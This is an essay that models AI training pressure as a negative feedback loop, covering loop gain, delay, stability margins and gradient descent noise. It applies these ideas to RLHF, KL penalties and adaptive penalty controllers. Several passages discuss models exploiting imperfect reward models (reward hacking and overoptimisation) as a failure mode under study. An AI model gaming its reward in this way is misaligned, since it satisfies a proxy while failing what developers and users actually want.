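# Loop Gain and Stability in Negative Feedback as a Model for Optimisation Pressure on AI Systems

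## Feedback loops, loop gain and their counterparts in AI training

Negative feedback holds a quantity near a chosen value. A device measures the quantity, and the gap between the measurement and the chosen value drives a correction that shrinks the gap. Steam-engine governors, amplifiers and temperature controllers all work this way. A weak correction leaves most of the error in place. Strengthening it reduces the error, but past some point the correction is too large and comes too late. The quantity then goes past the level at which it would settle (overshoot) and may keep swinging above and below that level by growing amounts (oscillation).

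AI developers use measured errors too. They score a model's outputs, and a training algorithm changes the model to improve the score. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and many researchers have studied what goes wrong when training pushes hard on a proxy. One possible explanation, drawn from the engineers' trade-off, is that more pressure helps up to a limit, beyond which the process becomes unstable. A competing explanation is that training stays entirely stable but settles, very accurately, on the wrong target. The difference matters in practice because reducing the pressure would fix instability but not a faulty proxy.

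### The parts of a loop

A room with an electric heater can serve as an example of a feedback loop. The set point is the temperature that the loop should hold, say 20 °C. The sensor is a thermometer, and the error is the set point minus the reading. A controller turns the error into heating power. The power varies with the error in this example because that is easier to analyse than the on-off switching of most household thermostats, which keeps the temperature cycling. Delay is the time between a change in the room and the correction. It arises because the thermometer takes a while to register a draught and the heater takes a while to warm up.

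Suppose the controller supplies 1.5 kilowatts for each degree of error, and each sustained kilowatt leaves the room 6 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. One degree of error then produces 9 degrees of warming, so the loop gain, L, is 9. Loop gain is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, writes it as a product, L = KG, with K for the controller and G for the system under control. L therefore depends on the room as well as the controller. The same controller has a higher loop gain in a better insulated room, because each kilowatt warms that room more.

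The loop gain determines how much error remains. Let the room settle at 10 °C with the heater off, so that the gap to close is 10 degrees. With the heater on, the temperature is 10 plus L times the error. The error e therefore satisfies e = 10 − Le, which gives

e = 10 / (1 + L).

The loop leaves a fraction 1/(1 + L) of the original gap. At L = 9, 10% of the gap remains and the room settles at 19 °C. With eleven times the gain, at L = 99, 1% remains and the room settles at 19.9 °C. The same formula applies to electronics. Analog Devices' *Loop Gain and its Effect on Analog Control Systems* works through an amplifier circuit whose output is about 9% off its ideal value at a loop gain of 10 and about 1% off at a loop gain of 100.

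A controller can remove the leftover error if it acts on the error accumulated over time, a technique called integral action. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) proves this by contradiction. If the error settled at a nonzero value, the accumulated correction would keep growing, so the loop would not have settled. The proof assumes that the loop is stable, and it applies to the error the sensor measures, which may differ from the true error.

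Delay limits how far engineers can turn up the gain. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives the everyday example of the lag between adjusting a thermostat and feeling the change, and shows a control law that works well on one system but makes it unstable when extra delay enters the loop. The controller then amplifies the swings it should damp. The stability limit is the gain above which disturbances grow instead of dying out, and longer delays generally lower it.

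### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text. A number called the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that in fact came next. The algorithm computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the direction and steepness in which the loss rises, and then takes a small step the other way:

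new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

The step size, or learning rate, sets how far the parameters move per unit of gradient. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient before applying it, but the step size still scales the update. For a language model with 12 billion parameters, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 323,459 pretraining steps, a peak step size of 0.0003 and about 33.6 million tokens of text per step at full batch size.

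A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions helpfully. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then, usually, apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and each update raises the probability of the answers that scored well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that made this approach standard. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the outputs of OpenAI's models. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

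The reward model is a proxy, and developers know that it is an imperfect one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, a model that simply maximises the learned reward may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is zero when the two agree. Training then maximises

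average reward − β × KL(model, reference),

where the reference is normally the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Much current training omits the reward model, the penalty or both. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes replacing the reward model with a deterministic checker, such as a unit test or a theorem prover, that scores each answer. The Mellum 2 team used code tests and a checker for mathematical answers, along with a language model as judge for free-form text. They set the KL coefficient to zero, as recent large open systems also do, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report*. A clipping rule and short runs of 500 and 100 steps still restrained the training. The rule removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one update, or to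 cut it by more than 20%.

### Four places where a gain could sit

At least four quantities in such a pipeline could act as a gain, each in a different loop, so no single parameter sets the "optimisation pressure".

| Candidate gain | Set point | Sensor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Zero gradient: the bottom of a valley in the loss | The gradient, computed on a batch of data | One step, or more if the data come from an older copy of the model |
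| Weight on the proxy relative to the KL penalty (1/β) | The outputs that the proxy scores highest | Reward model or grader | The time from sampling an answer to the update that uses its score |
| Speed at which a penalty coefficient responds to violations | The developer's limit, such as a target KL | A running measurement of the limited quantity | The updates it takes for a changed penalty to alter the model |
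| Size and frequency of corrections between model versions | The behaviour that the developer intends | Evaluations, user ratings, incident reports | The time from one version to the next, often weeks or months |

The step size is the closest match to an engineer's gain. Near a minimum of the loss, the slope equals the curvature times the distance from the minimum, so each step corrects a fraction of that distance equal to the step size times the curvature. That product is the loop gain, with the step size as K and the curvature as G. But the parameters accumulate every correction, which is integral action, so no error is left over and the 1/(1 + L) rule does not apply. The loop gain instead determines speed and stability. The loop also has a small delay. During reinforcement learning, the Mellum 2 system generated answers on one set of processors and updated the model on another, and its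 designers capped the age of any answer at two training steps. They also used a peak step size of 0.000001, about 300 times smaller than the pretraining peak, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the stages used different optimisers.

With 1/β, by contrast, the 1/(1 + L) rule does apply, at least in an idealised case. Suppose the reference model's answers average 200 words, with a bell-shaped spread, and the reward peaks at 300 words and falls off with the square of the distance from that peak. The distribution that maximises reward minus penalty is also bell-shaped, and its average falls short of 300 by 100/(1 + L) words, where L is the variance of the reference lengths times the curvature of the reward, divided by β. Halving β doubles L. The model averages 290 words at L = 9 and 299 at L = 99. The formula produces no oscillation, however small β becomes. If training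 at a small β does turn unstable, the cause must lie in how the algorithm reaches the optimum, where step size and delay matter again. When developers set β to zero, 1/β has no finite value, so it cannot be the quantity they are keeping within safe bounds.

A penalty coefficient that adjusts itself is literally a control loop. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose a target for the KL and had the training program adjust β to reach it. At each update, the program computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clipped it to ±0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × error, where 0.1 is the controller gain. Clipping limits the change in β to 2% per update, so doubling it takes 35 consecutive updates at the limit. The paper calls this a proportional controller, but each error changes β from its previous value, so β accumulates past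 errors, which makes this integral control. Some methods for training under constraints adjust a penalty weight, called a multiplier, on the same principle, raising it when the model violates a constraint and lowering it when there is slack.

The loop between model versions is the slowest and the least formal. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the last two stages of their recipe indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best model and using them to train a new reward model and then a new language model. Their own prompts came largely from people using earlier versions, but most of their comparisons involved outputs of models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the loop was only partly closed. Gain here is the size of the change in behaviour a developer makes per unit of reported fault, and nobody records it. A developer can also make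 this kind of correction within a single training run. In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the language model was still changing.

### Strength and amount

Writers on AI use "optimisation pressure" to mean either the strength of each correction or the total amount of optimisation. A hundred small steps and ten steps ten times as large may move a model equally far, but only the large steps risk overshooting a narrow valley in the loss. Step size and the response speed of a penalty are measures of strength. The number of updates and the KL distance from the reference model are measures of amount. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to amount when it describes a model as using a "KL budget" during training.

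The strength of optimisation pressure, 1/β, influences the amount, which is how far from the reference a model will end up if training runs to completion. But the same strength can produce different amounts. Ziegler and colleagues built their controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL values, which made the resulting models hard to compare.

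Loop gain measures the strength of feedback, not how long it has been applied. A thermostat that has settled at 19.9 °C does no harm by running for another week, and whether it oscillates depends on its gain and delay. So if the damage from training against a proxy depends on the total distance the model travels, regardless of the size of its steps, then loop gain is the wrong variable.

### Instability and the wrong target

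If the room's thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the controller receives a reading of 20 when the room is at 22, so it works towards 22. Bechhoefer notes that a feedback loop cannot separate its set point from errors in its sensor, because the two enter the loop as a single signal. With the same heater as before, the room settles at 20 °C when L = 5, at 20.8 °C when L = 9 and at almost 21.9 °C when L = 99. At L = 5, the leftover error and the thermometer's error happen to cancel. Raising the gain shrinks the leftover error but not the thermometer's, so the room ends up closer to a full 2 degrees too warm. The loop never oscillates, and its readings get closer to 20 as the gain rises.

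Answer length behaves the same way. If readers want 250 words but the reward peaks at 300, L = 1 gives 250 words and L = 99 gives 299. Improving the proxy further while the true objective gets worse is called overoptimisation, and in these examples it happens without any instability.

A reward model's error can grow with the amount of optimisation, whereas a faulty thermometer stays 2 degrees off however warm the room gets. The reward model learns from a particular range of outputs, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that its training data stop resembling the outputs it has to score as the language model moves away from where it began. They gave this as one reason for the KL penalty and as the reason for collecting new human judgements during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, treats the strength of optimisation pressure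 and the reliability of the reward signal as separate sources of failure, and holds that reducing the first does not fix the second.

### Observations that would decide between them

True quality that rises with optimisation pressure and then falls does not prove that a feedback loop is unstable, because the room with the bad thermometer produces the same pattern. A jumpy training curve does not prove it either. When the loss spiked early in Mellum 2's pretraining, the team traced the spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as sequences filled with a single token, and filtered it out.

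Instability has more specific signs. Disturbances should die out below a threshold gain and grow above it, and adding delay alone should lower that threshold. The controlled quantity should swing to both sides of its settling level. The instability should also appear in the sensor's own readings, as a loss, reward or measured KL that oscillates or diverges, and it should stop when the gain is reduced.

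It would be evidence against the feedback model if the proxy score climbed smoothly while an independent measure of quality declined, or if damage depended on the AI system's total distance from the reference regardless of how fast it moved. It would also be evidence against the model if extra delay made no difference, or if a lower gain only postponed the same end state. Several of these checks require a second measure of quality that isn't used in training, because the proxy score alone can't show whether the proxy is faulty. The results may well differ among the four gains. Researchers can vary a step size or a penalty's response speed and rerun the experiment. Corrections between versions of an AI model are much harder to test, because each release changes many things at once and developers don't repeat a release with a smaller correction.

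## Mathematical theory: how gain affects accuracy, speed and stability

The formula 1/(1 + L) gives the error that remains once a loop has settled, but not how long settling takes or whether the loop settles at all. Both depend on timing, so we now need an equation for how the heated room's temperature changes over time.

### One loop at different gains

Let x be the room's temperature in degrees above its unheated level, and let r be the rise that the owner wants. At each time step the room loses a tenth of its extra warmth, and the heater adds warmth in proportion to the error:

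x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1K(r − x(t)).

K sets the strength of the correction. A constant correction of one unit adds 0.1 degrees per step, and x rises until the 10% loss cancels it, at x = 1. The loop gain for steady signals is therefore K. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) confirms that the remaining error is r/(1 + K).

Now suppose that an open door knocks x away from the level at which it had settled. Each step multiplies the deviation by

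0.9 − 0.1K.

If this multiplier is between 0 and 1, x approaches the settling level from one side. If it is negative, x crosses the settling level at every step, which engineers call ringing. If its magnitude exceeds 1, the deviation grows.

| K | Error left over | Multiplier | What a deviation does | Steps until at most 1% of it remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.9 | Fades | 44 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 | Fades | 7 |
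| 9 | 10% | 0 | Vanishes | 1 |
| 14 | 6.7% | −0.5 | Rings and fades | 7 |
| 18 | 5.3% | −0.9 | Rings and fades | 44 |
| 19 | 5% on average | −1 | Swings for ever | Never |
| 20 | Never settles | −1.1 | Swings and grows | Never |

Raising the gain up to K = 9 makes the loop both more accurate and faster. At K = 9 the error is a tenth of the original gap, and settling takes one step instead of 44. Past 9 the loop still becomes more accurate, but it rings, overshooting and undershooting its final value before it settles. With r = 10 and K = 18, x starts at 0, jumps to 18, drops to 1.8, climbs to 16.4 and falls to 3.3, closing in slowly on 9.47. It takes as long to settle as a room with no control. Doubling K from 9 to 18 reduces the error only from 10% to 5.3%, and no stable setting of this controller gets it below 5%.

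At K = 19 the swings neither grow nor shrink, but the loop is still unstable by the usual definition. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability*, a stable system produces a bounded output in response to any bounded input. At K = 19, a small push that alternates in direction, in time with the swings, would make them grow without limit.

### A measurement that arrives one step late

Suppose that the thermometer's reading is one step old when the controller uses it, so that x(t−1) replaces x(t) in the error term. The settled error doesn't change, because in a settled room an old reading is as good as a new one. The stability limit changes a great deal. Each deviation now depends on the two before it, and the solutions of

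z² − 0.9z + 0.1K = 0

take over the job of the single multiplier. They become complex numbers, which means ringing, once K passes about 2. From there on their size is the square root of 0.1K, so it reaches 1 at K = 10.

The delay roughly halves the stability limit, from K = 19 to K = 10, and does more harm at moderate gain than that suggests. K = 9 was the ideal setting with a prompt thermometer, but with the late one the swings shrink by only 5% per step, so the room settles more slowly than it would with no control. The loop now settles fastest at K = 2, which leaves a third of the original gap.

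If the reading is two steps old, the limit drops to about 6.5. Further delay lowers it again, but never below 1. This follows from the small gain theorem, which FBSwiki's *Frequency Domain Analysis* lists among the basic results. Under this theorem, a loop is stable if the gains of its parts multiply to less than 1, because a signal that shrinks on every trip around the loop dies out, however long each trip takes. But a loop gain below 1 leaves more than half of the original error in place, so very few engineers would be content with it.

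### Why lag turns negative feedback positive

A feedback loop affects slow and fast waves differently. Frequency is the number of cycles a wave completes per unit of time, and a linear loop (one in which doubling every input doubles every output) changes only a wave's size and timing. Engineers express the timing as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. A correction that lags by a few degrees still opposes the error that caused it, but one that lags by 180° arrives half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, so it pushes x in the direction it is already going. Feedback designed to be negative then acts as positive feedback for that wave.

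The returning wave dies away if it comes back smaller than it went out. Analog Devices gives the borderline case for an amplifier, which oscillates when the loop gain is exactly 1 and the phase shift is 180°.

In the room, the fastest possible wave changes sign at every step. Without the heater, x would fall from +1 to 0.9 in one step, so the heater must supply −1.9 to bring it to −1. At 0.1 degrees per unit, that takes 19 units of correction. The loop gain for this wave is therefore K/19, although for a steady signal it is K. The correction arrives half a cycle late, so the wave sustains itself when K/19 = 1. Following a signal round the loop thus gives the same limit as before, K = 19. The late thermometer adds lag to every wave, so the correction is now half a cycle late for a slower wave. The room damps this wave less, and it sustains itself at K = 10, with a period of 5.7 steps.

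Harry Nyquist made this reasoning exact in 1932. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) present it as a thought experiment in which we cut the loop at one point, send in a wave of a given frequency, and record the size and angle of what comes back. Together these make one complex number, L, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. L leaves out the minus sign of negative feedback, so L = −1 means that the wave returns unchanged and can sustain itself. As the frequency varies, L traces a curve. If the system is stable with the loop cut, it is stable with the loop closed exactly when the curve makes no net turn around −1. To check this, Åström and Murray suggest placing a pin at −1, running a string from the pin to the curve, and seeing whether the string has wound around the pin after its other end has followed the whole curve.

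The curve for the room is a circle that crosses the horizontal axis at K and −K/19. Raising K enlarges the circle, and once K exceeds 19, the point −1 is inside it.

Nyquist needed a criterion based on how many times the curve winds around −1, because the size of a returning wave doesn't always determine whether a loop is stable. Åström and Murray give an example of a stable closed loop in which a wave of one frequency returns in phase and twelve times as large, and a wave of a higher frequency returns in phase and 4.5 times as large. The curve passes to the left of −1 and then doubles back, so it makes no net turn around that point. Cutting the gain to a sixth of its original value puts −1 between the two crossings and makes the loop unstable, while cutting it to a twentieth makes the loop stable again. Engineers who ran into this in feedback amplifiers called it conditional stability. Lowering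 the gain is usually the right remedy for an oscillating loop, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

### Margins

Engineers never know a system exactly, so they set the gain below its limit. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees, and the delay margin is the same tolerance expressed as time. Åström and Murray consider a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30° to 60° reasonable.

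The room's gain margin is 19/K. A margin between 2 and 5 means a K between 3.8 and 9.5, so a cautious engineer accepts an error between 9.5% and 21%, although the loop would still be barely stable at 5%. A well-known tuning rule from the 1940s, by Ziegler and Nichols, sets the gain to half the value at which the system starts to oscillate, which gives K = 9.5 here. Åström and Murray think the Ziegler–Nichols rules use too little information about the system and produce loops that lack robustness, and the room example supports this. At K = 9 the gain margin is 2.1 and the phase margin is 67°, both respectable, but the delay margin is only 1.2 steps. A single late reading brings the loop close to its limit, and a reading two steps old makes it unstable.

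A loop can have good gain and phase margins and still respond badly. Åström and Murray construct one with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70°, both more than designers usually require, that oscillates strongly when the set point changes. Its curve stays far from −1 in the two directions that the margins measure but comes close to it in between. They therefore recommend also checking the shortest distance from the curve to −1, which is 0.27 in this loop, and give 0.5 to 0.8 as reasonable values.

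### Which disturbances feedback reduces

That distance has a direct meaning. Take a record of how the system would have wandered without control, and compare it with how it wanders, under the same disturbances, when the loop is closed. At each frequency, feedback multiplies the wandering by the size of

S = 1/(1 + L),

the sensitivity function. This is the 1/(1 + L) of the settled error, with L now a complex number that differs from one frequency to the next. Where S is smaller than 1 in size, feedback helps. Where L is near −1, the denominator is near zero and feedback makes matters worse. The largest value of S is one divided by the shortest distance to −1, and Åström notes that keeping it at 2 or below guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of about 30°.

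At K = 9, the room's loop cuts slow disturbances to a tenth of their size but multiplies the fastest by 1.9. It reduces disturbances with periods longer than 5.7 steps and amplifies those with shorter periods. At K = 18, it cuts slow disturbances to one nineteenth of their size and multiplies the fastest by 19.

The symmetry of the last pair reflects a theorem by Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers. Under certain conditions, the logarithm of the size of S, added up over all frequencies, is zero. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. Stein (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, treats this result as a conservation law and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

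Chen's *Essentials of Control Systems* sets out the conditions under which this holds, which differ between loops that act continuously and loops that act in steps. For loops that act in steps, like the room's, the effect is very hard to avoid. The logarithms of S sum to exactly zero as long as today's correction cannot influence today's reading and the system doesn't drift away by itself. In the example, the geometric mean of S over all frequencies is therefore 1 at every stable K, so turning up the gain only moves disturbance from slow waves to fast ones.

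A continuous loop obeys the same law if, at high frequencies, its gain falls faster than in inverse proportion to frequency. If the gain falls more slowly, total reduction and total amplification need not be equal. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, analyse such a loop, where total reduction exceeds total amplification by π/2. They also derive a version of the law that explains this difference. For a system that is stable on its own, the difference depends on how much feedback increases the system's speed, measured as the total of the decay rates of all its modes (the separate patterns in which it returns to rest). If feedback increases this total, it reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. If it only redistributes speed among the modes, total reduction and total amplification are equal.

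Stein argues that the strict version constrains real designs because hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, a limit he calls the available bandwidth. To keep S only slightly above 1 over a wide range, a designer must control the loop's response precisely throughout that range. All the amplification therefore has to fit below the available bandwidth, and it can't be spread arbitrarily thin over a finite range. This answers an old argument that the strict version has no practical effect because a designer could spread the amplification over a continuous loop's infinite range of high frequencies until it was too small to notice. I find no good reply to Stein for physical machines, and a loop that works in steps has no infinite range to begin with.

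The law does not determine how much disturbance occurs at each frequency. If draughts in the room are slow, as most are, then K = 9 removes nearly all of their effect, and amplifying fast waves does almost no harm. The trade-off is bad only when there are high-frequency disturbances or noise to amplify. Thermometer noise is often high-frequency, and feedback passes a share of sensor error straight into x.

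### Does higher gain cost speed?

The speed of a feedback loop can be measured in several ways. Rise time is how long the output takes to first get near its new level. Settling time is how long it takes to get there and stay. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies that the loop can follow. A ringing loop can have a short rise time but a long settling time. Partly because "speed" has these different meanings, the example only partly supports the common description of the engineers' trade-off as accuracy against speed, in which a high-gain loop is precise but slow.

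Three continuous systems show how the effect of gain depends on the amount of lag. The first has one store of heat, like the room if the controller could act at every instant. The second behaves like a weight on a damped spring and comes from Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019). The third, which Åström and Murray use, has three lags in a row, as when a heater warms a radiator, the radiator warms the air and the air warms the thermometer. All three leave the same error, 50% at a gain of 1 and 17% at a gain of 5. The settling times below follow from the equations and are in each system's own time units.

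| System | Time for a deviation to shrink a hundredfold, gain 1 | The same, gain 5 | Stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag | 2.3 | 0.8 | None |
| Damped spring | 9.2 | 9.2 | None |
| Three lags | 9.2 | 32 | 8 |

In the system with one lag, raising the gain improves accuracy and speed by the same factor, however high the gain goes. In the system with the spring, more gain makes the oscillation faster but doesn't change how quickly it dies out. It also raises the largest amplification of any disturbance from about 1.3 times to about 2.3. Only the system with three lags slows down as the claim predicts, and only in settling. When the set point changes, x first reaches its eventual level after 1.5 time units at a gain of 5, compared with 3.0 at a gain of 1, but then takes more than three times as long to stop swinging.

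The one-lag system also shows that the room's limit of 19 comes from the controller measuring only once per step and holding its correction until the next measurement, rather than from the physics of the room. If it measured ten times as often, the equation would have 0.99 in place of 0.9 and 0.01K in place of 0.1K, and the limit would be 199. The purely continuous version has no limit, but it is an idealisation. Every real sensor and heater adds some lag, and with enough lags there is a limit again.

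The claim also comes from confusing loop gain with closed-loop gain, the factor by which the whole circuit multiplies its input. Amplifier designers know that raising closed-loop gain reduces bandwidth. In an Analog Devices example, raising a voltage regulator's closed-loop gain from 10 to 10,000 cuts its useful frequency range from 100 kilohertz to 100 hertz. But raising closed-loop gain means feeding back a smaller fraction of the output, which lowers the loop gain. So in this circuit, less loop gain makes the response both slower and less accurate, the opposite of the claimed effect.

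Higher loop gain does make correction slower when a designer has to slow the loop to keep it stable. Suppose the owner of the room wants an error of 1%, which takes K = 99, five times the stability limit. The designer can keep the loop stable by making the heater move only a small fraction of the way towards its commanded power at each step. The loop gain is then low for fast waves but still 99 for steady signals. With the best choice of fraction, about one part in 4,000, the loop is stable and doesn't ring, but a deviation fades by only about 5% per step, half as fast as in the room with no control.

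Delay makes this kind of slowing necessary. The Lund lecture gives a rule of thumb that the crossover frequency, at which the loop gain has fallen to 1, should stay below about 1.6 divided by the delay, in radians per unit of time. The crossover frequency roughly measures how quickly the loop can act. A loop with a slow sensor can have high gain for slow disturbances, but its gain must fall to 1 before the disturbances become fast enough for the delay to reverse the correction.

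### Removing the error without raising the gain

If the only reason to raise K were to reduce the leftover error, integral action would be better, because it removes that error at any stable gain. With K = 9 and r = 10, the room settles at x = 9. If we then add a second term to the correction, equal to 5 times the running total of errors from that moment on, the next values of x are 9.5, 9.75 and 9.875. The shortfall halves at every step while K stays at 9.

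The accumulating (integral) term has its own stability limit, which is 20 in this example. Åström and Murray show the usual pattern in their three-lag system, where the output approaches the set point slowly with a little integral action, and arrives sooner but oscillates with more.

A loop can settle with no measured error whether its gain is high or low, so its accuracy is no evidence of its gain.

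### Systems that drift away by themselves

The room forgives neglect. With the heater off, it returns to its natural temperature and stays there. Other systems do the opposite. A stick balanced on a fingertip falls, faster and faster, unless someone keeps correcting it. Changing a single number turns the example into a system like this:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.1K(r − x(t)).

Without control, any deviation grows by 10% per step. With control, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − 0.1K, so it shrinks only if K lies between 1 and 21. The loop is now unstable if the gain is too low as well as if it is too high. Just above the minimum gain, the loop is stable but very inaccurate. At K = 2, for example, x settles at twice the set point. At K = 11, the error is 10% and a deviation vanishes in one step.

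For a system with one unstable mode without feedback, Nyquist's criterion requires the curve to go round −1 exactly once, anticlockwise. The curve here is a circle that crosses the horizontal axis at −K and −K/21, so it encloses −1 if and only if K is between 1 and 21. Åström and Murray give the example of an upside-down pendulum, which their controller can hold up only if its gain exceeds 0.5.

Delay lowers the maximum permitted gain K but leaves the minimum unchanged. With a reading one step old, K must lie between 1 and 10. With a reading two steps old, the maximum falls to 5.9, and by the time the reading is ten steps old, no K works. This system may therefore have no safe gain, whereas a system that is stable on its own always has one, even if that gain is too low to be useful.

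A person balancing a stick faces the same constraint, since shorter sticks fall faster but human reaction time doesn't change. Åström puts the lag in the human nervous system at 0.07 seconds and calculates that a person can reliably balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre. A camera-based controller with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one of 4 centimetres. Stein reaches a similar figure for people from Bode's integral, which sets a stricter limit for systems that drift. For these systems, the logarithms of S add up to a positive number that grows with the speed of the drift, so amplification must outweigh reduction. In the example with 1.1, the geometric mean of S is 1.1, whatever the value of K. Stein used the same calculation to show that no controller could have met the stability specification for one experimental aircraft.

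### When the correction reaches its maximum

The analysis so far assumes that doubling the error doubles the correction, but real devices can only correct so much. A heater, for example, has a maximum power and cannot cool. Engineers call this limit saturation, and its effect depends on the kind of system.

In the ordinary room, saturation can keep an instability bounded. At K = 20 the equation predicts swings that grow forever, partly because it allows the heater to deliver negative heat. If the heater's output cannot fall below zero, then with r = 10 the temperature ends up oscillating indefinitely between about 9.0 and 10.1. Someone who saw only this record would find a small, regular oscillation and might not guess that the loop was past its stability limit. Past that limit, the linear theory predicts that small deviations grow. Saturation often turns this growth into a persistent oscillation,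 so a bounded oscillation does not prove that a loop is stable.

In the system that drifts, saturation limits how large a disturbance the controller can correct. If r = 0 and the correction can never exceed 20 units, the controller can move x by at most 2 degrees per step. At x = 19 the drift adds 1.9 degrees, so the controller can bring x back. At x = 21 the drift adds 2.1 degrees, and x escapes however large K is. Stein states the general result that a system that is unstable without control, and whose corrections have a maximum size, can be stable only locally. It recovers from small disturbances but not from a large enough one, and tests with small disturbances don't show how large a disturbance it can withstand.

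Saturation also undermines integral action. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully and the car still slows. The running total of errors keeps growing during the climb, even though a larger command has no effect. When the car returns to its set speed, 25 seconds after meeting the hill, the total is so large that the throttle stays fully open. The car overshoots and takes about another 15 seconds to come back. Engineers call this windup, and prevent it by feeding the difference between the commanded and actual throttle back into the running total, which stops the total from growing while the throttle is at its limit. In the simulation, this removes the large overshoot without changing the controller's gains.

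## Mathematical theory: training and retraining as feedback loops

The equation for the heated room needs only small changes to describe gradient descent. Suppose that a model has a single parameter, w, and that its loss has the shape of a bowl with its lowest point at w*:

loss = ½λ(w − w*)².

The slope at w is λ(w − w*), where λ is the curvature, and each update subtracts the step size, η, times that slope. The deviation e = w − w* therefore follows

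e(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)e(t).

It shrinks if the loop gain, ηλ, is between 0 and 2. *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also calls this product the loop gain.

| ηλ | Multiplier | What a deviation does | Steps until at most 1% of it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Fades | 44 |
| 1 | 0 | Vanishes | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Rings and fades | 7 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | Rings and fades | 44 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | Swings and grows | Never |

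The room had the same multipliers at K = 0, 9, 14, 18 and 20. Unlike the room, gradient descent has integral action, so every stable row of the table converges exactly to w*. Without noise, a larger step speeds convergence until ηλ = 1 and slows it beyond that, but never improves the final accuracy. Better final accuracy is the main reason to raise a thermostat's gain, so that reason doesn't apply here.

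### Noise in the gradient

In practice the training program estimates the gradient from a batch of data, so each estimate contains a random error. Let the variance of that error be σ². Each update shrinks the old deviation and adds fresh noise with variance η²σ². Once the process has settled, the variance v of the deviation must reproduce itself from one step to the next:

v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²σ², which gives v = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

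*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and converts it into a lasting excess loss of ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)). When λ = σ² = 1, the variance is 0.05 at ηλ = 0.1, 1 at ηλ = 1, 3 at ηλ = 1.5 and 19 at ηλ = 1.9. Any increase in step size therefore reduces accuracy, even far below the stability limit. Deviations are corrected equally fast at ηλ = 0.1 and ηλ = 1.9, but the variance is 361 times as large at 1.9.

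A common approximation treats training as a continuous flow and predicts a variance of ησ²/(2λ). *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) shows that this formula is accurate only for small steps. The predicted variance is too low by a factor of 2 at ηλ = 1 and by a factor of 20 at ηλ = 1.9.

Gradient noise acts like thermometer noise in the room, because it enters through the sensor and the gain passes it on. For noise that hits the parameters directly, like a draught, *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives a variance of ω²/(ηλ(2 − ηλ)), where ω² is the variance of each hit. The result is 5.3ω² at ηλ = 0.1, falls to ω² at ηλ = 1, and rises back to 5.3ω² at ηλ = 1.9. The same equation holds if the minimum jumps at random between steps, as it might when developers keep replacing the data or the reward model.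 Unlike with gradient noise, more gain improves accuracy up to a point, as it does in the room. When both kinds of noise are present, the best step size lies somewhere between zero and 1/λ.

So far σ² has been constant, but batches of data can disagree more about the gradient the further w is from w*. Suppose that the noise has variance Γe², so that it grows with the deviation. The inequality in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) then amounts to a stricter stability condition,

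ηλ(1 + Γ/λ²) < 2.

If the noise is typically as large as the gradient, Γ equals λ² and the limit drops from 2 to 1. Between 1 and 2, the deviation still shrinks on average, but its variance grows exponentially. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) also treats staying below 2 as necessary but not sufficient for stability in noisy training.

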